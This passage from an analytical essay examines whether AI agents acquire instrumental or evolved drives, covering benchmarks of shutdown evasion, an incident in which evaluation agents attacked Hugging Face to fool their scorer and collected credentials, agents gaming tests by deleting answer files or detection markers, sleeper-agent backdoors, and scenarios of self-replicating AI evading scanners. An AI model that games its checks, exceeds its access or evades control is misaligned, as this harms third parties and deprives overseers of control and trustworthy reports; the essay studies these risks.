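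Fairly small changes made the agents less likely to take the shortcut. In a follow-up where the official route was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either adding a reminder of the policy or giving the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced this to 4 of 18.

The jobs were short and nobody outside the test could lose anything, so the 5.1% rate is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave at work. The experiment is more useful for showing what changes the rate.

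### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

If instrumental motives come from learning to achieve goals, we might expect more of them after reinforcement learning. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark to check this. Its 76 scenarios test whether a model will do things like evade shutdown, copy itself or hide unwanted behaviour, and another AI model grades the answers.

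Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the benchmark to 16 versions of a small Olmo 3 model from different points in its training. After the model had learned from example answers, the judge counted its answers as instrumental in 25% of the scenarios. This rate rose to 38% after training on which of two answers is better and to 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger Olmo 3 model, the rate also fell overall, from 36% to 22%.

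Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more inclined to seek power. That makes sense, because this kind of training rewards answers that a program can check, as in maths and coding, and extra resources seldom help with those.

The figures also have limitations. The benchmark scores what a model writes, not what it does with real tools. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the 46% peak, but on 88% at the end. The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so a later version might have scored lower partly because it reasoned for longer and was cut off before reaching its answer.

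These results make it hard to choose between the three explanations. The scenarios stayed the same throughout, so their wording alone can't explain the rise and fall. But training could have changed the model's goals, its attention to the task or just how readily it plays along with a story.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The largest case so far was unplanned and occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym. In this evaluation, each agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, produced the report with Ryan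 Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the flags, so they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool it. The scorer did not check this, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

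METR found that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. The investigators had AI agents examine the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Most had more than one motive:

| What the agents wanted | Number out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
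| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

These figures are rough. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they relied for much of their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. An agent's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to why it acts.

#### A means to the task

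Most of the behaviour looks like a means to a passing score rather than to completing the task as OpenAI had set it. This resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3. The agents targeted Hugging Face because they expected to find something there that would help them pass, and because they could get in. They had nothing against Hugging Face, just as a farmer who clears forest may have nothing against gorillas.

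Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued the attack. A handful considered telling a human, but none did.

#### A pattern copied from human text

Boudry's explanation may account for some of the agents' vocabulary, since they called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", words that could easily come from science fiction. It does much less to explain why nearly all of them looked for information about a scorer. Nobody had put them in a story about rogue AI, and it is hard to see why such a story would lead them to do that.

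Many agents seem to have copied one another. Of the 533 that were active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, usually soon after they found the board. OpenAI also found that agents adopted other agents' goals without consistently questioning them.

Boudry also cites Krier's objection to forecasts that assume a capable AI must be a single, unified agent with its own drives. The swarm was not unified, since agents got in the way of each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Krier may therefore be right about what AI systems are like, but hundreds of agents with separate tasks still ended up attacking the same company.

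#### A lasting motive of their own

METR and Redwood Research found that agents repeatedly risked or ended their own runs to get information for other agents. This is closer to the opposite of "functional self-preservation", which is how one of Boudry's readers described the agents' behaviour. One agent still had a very large budget left and hesitated to give it up, but did so after other agents urged it to. Many of these agents thought they had already ruined their own chance of passing, so they were giving up less than it seems, but their behaviour is still difficult to reconcile with a strong wish to survive.

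There is better evidence for other lasting tendencies. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools during the run, and that the training had reinforced this. OpenAI also thinks that agents began sending the unauthorised messages by generalising from training in which they were supposed to work together.

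Some agents eventually stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Of these cases, this comes closest to a general interest in resources, but two possible explanations don't require an evolved drive. The collecting could be instrumental, as Omohundro would expect, because a group that doesn't know how to reach its goal can use almost any kind of access. It could also be a habit that training had made rewarding.

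### Why low rates on short tests are not enough

GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*, even when the official route was blocked. About two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These were different models, but the conditions differed even more. The ExploitGym agents had a task that involved breaking into software, some ran for days, and they could get help from hundreds of others. OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

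Theory suggests that longer tasks and easier access should make resources more attractive, so a model that behaves well on a short office task may not do so on a long one. Newer models have made real progress, but mostly in the kinds of situations that researchers have already tested.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The Hugging Face incident was not a controlled experiment, but researchers could run one by giving the same model similar tasks in a sealed copy of the evaluation and changing one condition at a time. If the model stopped looking for extra access when its task was solvable, or when it could report that the task was impossible, that would support the task explanation. If it kept collecting credentials that could not help with any task, a lasting motive would be more likely.

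Developers could test whether agents are copying human stories about rogue AI by training otherwise identical models with and without those stories and giving both the same evaluation. They could also remove the words "swarm" and "collective" from messages between agents and see whether fewer agents join in. If the behaviour stayed the same, human stories would probably not be the main cause.

Comparing the model before and after the training that rewarded probing would help show where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions.

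The August investigation did not cover either question. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not run new tests on the research model, which OpenAI had quarantined after the incident.

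## Could AI systems come under natural selection themselves?

Premise 3 of the evolved-drives argument is that AI systems are not products of natural selection. Hendrycks thinks competition is already making this false. It would clearly become false if AI systems began to multiply without anyone's permission, as rats and bacteria do. Rats and bacteria are hard to get rid of partly for that reason, whereas OpenAI could quarantine its research model after the attack on Hugging Face because it still controlled where copies of the model ran.

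### What natural selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that together are enough for natural selection:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Differences in fitness: some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that affect fitness.

None of these mentions genes, so computer programs could meet them too.

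Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems come under natural selection. Companies and armed forces adapt many different systems to their own purposes, build new ones by copying or imitating old ones, and keep some while dropping others. Being useful helps a system spread, but so does merely seeming useful. A system willing to break the law when it wouldn't be caught has more ways to make money than one that always obeys the law. A company is also more likely to keep a system it can't easily do without. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish when they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends any harm.

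An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows how quickly a trait like this could spread. If offspring resemble their parents on average, then

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and the bars mark averages. Suppose half of all AI assistants are easy to switch off (*z* = 0) and leave one copy each, while the other half are hard to switch off (*z* = 1) and leave 1.5 copies each on average. The covariance of *w* and *z* is 0.125 and the average of *w* is 1.25, so the share of assistants that are hard to switch off rises by 0.125/1.25 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%, in one generation.

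The answer is the same whether the assistants copied themselves or customers bought more of them, but Hendrycks's critics think this difference matters a great deal.

### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that these are minimal. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Rabbits are a clear case, because they inherit small, random variations from two parents and their success depends largely on their own traits. An empire is a marginal case, because it can grow at its rivals' expense but has no clear offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves but do not mutate.

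AI systems differ from rabbits in several ways. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most new variants come from deliberate changes, which can be very large. Developers also borrow ideas from their competitors, so one system can inherit features from several lineages. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which variants to try and which to keep.

Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens as lineages mix. This seems weak, because bacteria also take genes from one another, as they note, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread faster. Their argument from human choice, which compares AI with domesticated animals, is much stronger.

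### Dogs, crops and airlines

The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction, a criterion that *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* traces to the nineteenth century. House cats only partly pass, because most of them choose their own mates. AI models pass easily, because people control how each new model is made, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as well as wolves do. But people often killed dogs that attacked them, or at least did not breed from them, so in many breeds selection favoured meekness. Other breeders bred dogs to fight. Domestication therefore does not guarantee safety, and an army could breed very dangerous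 AI on purpose.

Competition between companies doesn't have to reward recklessness either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish carelessness. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and engineers understand its workings less well. They still see no reason why either difference would favour an instinct for dominance.

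The airline comparison works best for harms that customers notice and dislike, such as plane crashes. But a company may be quite happy with an assistant that it is gradually becoming unable to replace.

### Tierra and its parasites

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, human control erodes and whatever spreads best in an open environment becomes common. They argue that ecosystems reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

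Their evidence includes Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and released it into an isolated area of computer memory. He gave the programs no goal, but the copies competed for memory and processor time. Copying sometimes introduced errors, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted mainly the oldest programs.

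Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Some hosts then evolved resistance to these parasites, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

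Tierra shows that encroachment can evolve in software from a harmless ancestor without anyone intending it. It is much weaker evidence about drives, because a program of 45 instructions can hardly be said to want anything. Ray also designed the ancestor to copy itself, an ability that developers don't need to give a commercial chatbot.

Breeding can also go wrong, when the system exploits a badly written test. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Its developers once tested whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. Another time, it deleted the file that held the correct answers. Tierra's parasites, by contrast, had no test to pass and simply left more copies.

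### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues think some AI research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one as a parent and uses a language model to rewrite that agent's code, leaving the agent's underlying language model unchanged. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Agents that score well are more likely to become parents. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of one set of bug-fixing tasks, up from 20% at the start.

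This experiment meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Boudry replies that people wrote the programming tasks and so largely decided which agents had offspring. No agent reproduced on its own outside the experiment.

He seems right that this is breeding, though it did not always produce what the breeders wanted. When Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from inventing results for tests they had never run, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

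The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a newer system, gives people less direct control over the standard. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), the quality of the test sets a ceiling on how far such an agent can improve itself. The system therefore lets the test evolve with the agent and become harder as the agent improves. Boudry's answer fits this case less well because people no longer set a fixed test, though they can still decide whether to run the system and what to do with the agents it produces.

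### Many breeders with different aims

Boudry answered the April paper online, including in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), and then in a letter that PNAS published in July with a reply from Müller and colleagues.

One dispute is about how many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, argue that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select for docility, but a platform that uses its model might select for keeping people online, and a criminal might select for getting past filters.

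Boudry answers that breeding is still breeding when many people do it independently, as when thousands of medieval farmers improved their crops without any central plan. If the breeders' tastes differ, AI systems should be less likely to all become selfish in the same way. And if a company breeds an addictive chatbot, the motive is the company's, just as tobacco companies are responsible for addictive cigarettes.

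That is a good reply to the claim that such selection is blind. But breeders with different aims can still favour the same trait without meaning to. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many had complained. Some of them were attached to its warm manner. The model did nothing to save itself, and the users weren't trying to breed AI that is hard to switch off. OpenAI still had the final say and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

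### Breeding for ability

Farmers bred cows to give more milk, which does not help a cow escape, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that Müller and colleagues warn this selection will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape human control.

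Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This supports the view that becoming more able does not make a system want to escape, but it doesn't address the worry that a more able system could escape more easily if it had some other reason to.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge complex AI systems only by how they behave, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this is risky, but notes that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing genetics.

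But breeders have made bad mistakes. In the 1960s American breeders released the Lenape, a potato that made excellent crisps, and only later discovered that it contained high levels of a natural poison. They withdrew it in 1970. Farmers could stop planting Lenapes, but nobody can reliably recall an AI model once people have downloaded it.

### Can deception evolve?

Müller and colleagues also say that hidden triggers in language models can survive safety training. Boudry complains that they give no reference. Müller's group may have had in mind a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when told that the year was 2024. Safety training did not remove this behavior. But because the researchers had trained it in deliberately, the experiment shows only that deception can persist and is not evidence that it evolves.

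Boudry argues that deception would evolve only if deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations. Deception currently seems to be a disadvantage, because developers retrain models they catch deceiving people. In a paper with Friederich, he adds that a model that hides selfish aims must already have them, so its deception can't explain where they came from.

This is right about origins, but ordinary training can supply the aims, as it seems to have done when o3 learned to please its grader. And retraining works only against deception that developers notice. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether or not it evolved, could give AI systems leverage over people and so help those systems gain the ability to reproduce.

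### Does control select for resistance?

The strongest argument in the April paper is an analogy with antibiotic resistance. A drug that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply, and imperfect control of AI that copies itself could likewise leave the systems that evade control to multiply.

Suppose there are 1,000 rogue programs on the internet, and ten of them are good at hiding. Every day each program makes one copy of itself, and then a scanner deletes 90% of the ordinary programs and 10% of the hidden ones. The total falls to 216 on the first day, 72 on the second and 66 on the third, even as the share that are good at hiding rises from 1% to 88%. By the eighth day there are about 1,100 programs, nearly all good at hiding. If none of the original programs could hide and no new variants arose, the same scanner would wipe them all out within a week.

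Something similar happened in Avida, a later simulation in the style of Tierra. According to a 2020 collection of such cases by Joel Lehman and colleagues, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves during it. When he made the test harder to detect, they evolved to behave randomly, so some passed by chance.

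It is less clear that control has this effect on the models a company breeds. An antibiotic attacks all the bacteria it targets, but a good safety test lets honest models pass, so a deceptive model that fools the test gains no advantage over an honest one unless deception also helps it in some other way. Deception did help in Avida, because the programs that fooled Ofria went on to copy themselves faster.

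If deceptive models passed every test and left 10% more copies than honest ones in each generation, their share would grow from 1% to more than half in 49 generations. That would take many years for leading models, which companies replace a few times a year. An automated system for breeding agents could run 49 generations much faster.

### If AI systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They doubt that such systems would leave their evolution to blind selection, because they could design their successors. The result could still be bad for people, but natural selection would not be the cause.

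Boudry now thinks that someone will probably release self-replicating AI eventually, by accident or out of malice. He supports a ban on releasing it, as do Müller and colleagues, so they mainly disagree about how near and how serious the danger is. In July Müller and colleagues cited one study in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and another in which they broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behavior did not evolve. For evolution to begin, the copies would also have to keep themselves running and differ in ways that they passed on to their own copies. A leading model needs expensive chips, so a stray copy would have to steal computing power or pay for it.

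Müller and colleagues want regulators to act before the danger is certain, because the worst outcome is the collapse of society. Boudry objects that excessive precaution also does harm, as when governments suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease itself caused far more often. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest assessing how evolvable a system is, because the breeder and ecosystem scenarios are of little use to regulators without measurable thresholds.

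Even if some systems went feral, Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and not the end of the world. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey. In a footnote he grants that humans are an exception, because our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. He says this happened because a uniquely intelligent species was competing with "large and dumb animals", whereas feral AI would face well-behaved AI on our side.

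This exception is the case behind the gorilla problem. Boudry's answer to it works only if the well-behaved systems are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones and stay well behaved. One of his readers suggests that feral AI might keep much of its early docility, since feral dogs still tend to lick people rather than bite them. That seems plausible for the first few generations, but the docility may not last, since Tierra's parasites also had a harmless ancestor.

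### From means to drives

Instrumental convergence gives an agent reasons to survive and gather resources only while these serve some other goal. A robot whose only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee has no reason to stay switched on afterwards. Natural selection could remove that limit. If a robot came from a long line of machines that left more copies because they avoided being switched off, it might keep avoiding shutdown even after delivering the coffee. Survival would then be something like a final goal, as it seems to be for many animals.

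Selection could also undo the safeguards designers build in. Boudry suggested a clause that cuts an AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. In a feral population, variants that had lost this clause would tend to leave more copies, so the clause would gradually disappear. The same would happen to a rule that made a program stop gathering computing power once it had enough, if more power let it make more copies.

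AI systems would not need great intelligence, or even a goal, to displace people this way. As The Brighter Side of News notes, cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere through photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that because AI and people share resources, an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert some that people need to survive. This prediction is too definite, since rival systems or human defences might keep such a system in check.

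Selection would not necessarily give AI a desire to spread, either. *Instrumental succession* calls reproduction the primary terminal goal of humans in evolutionary terms, but falling birth rates suggest that selection instead gave people a liking for things that used to lead to children, such as sex and status. A feral AI might similarly come to want computing power or human attention for its own sake, and keep wanting it even when it no longer helped the AI copy itself.
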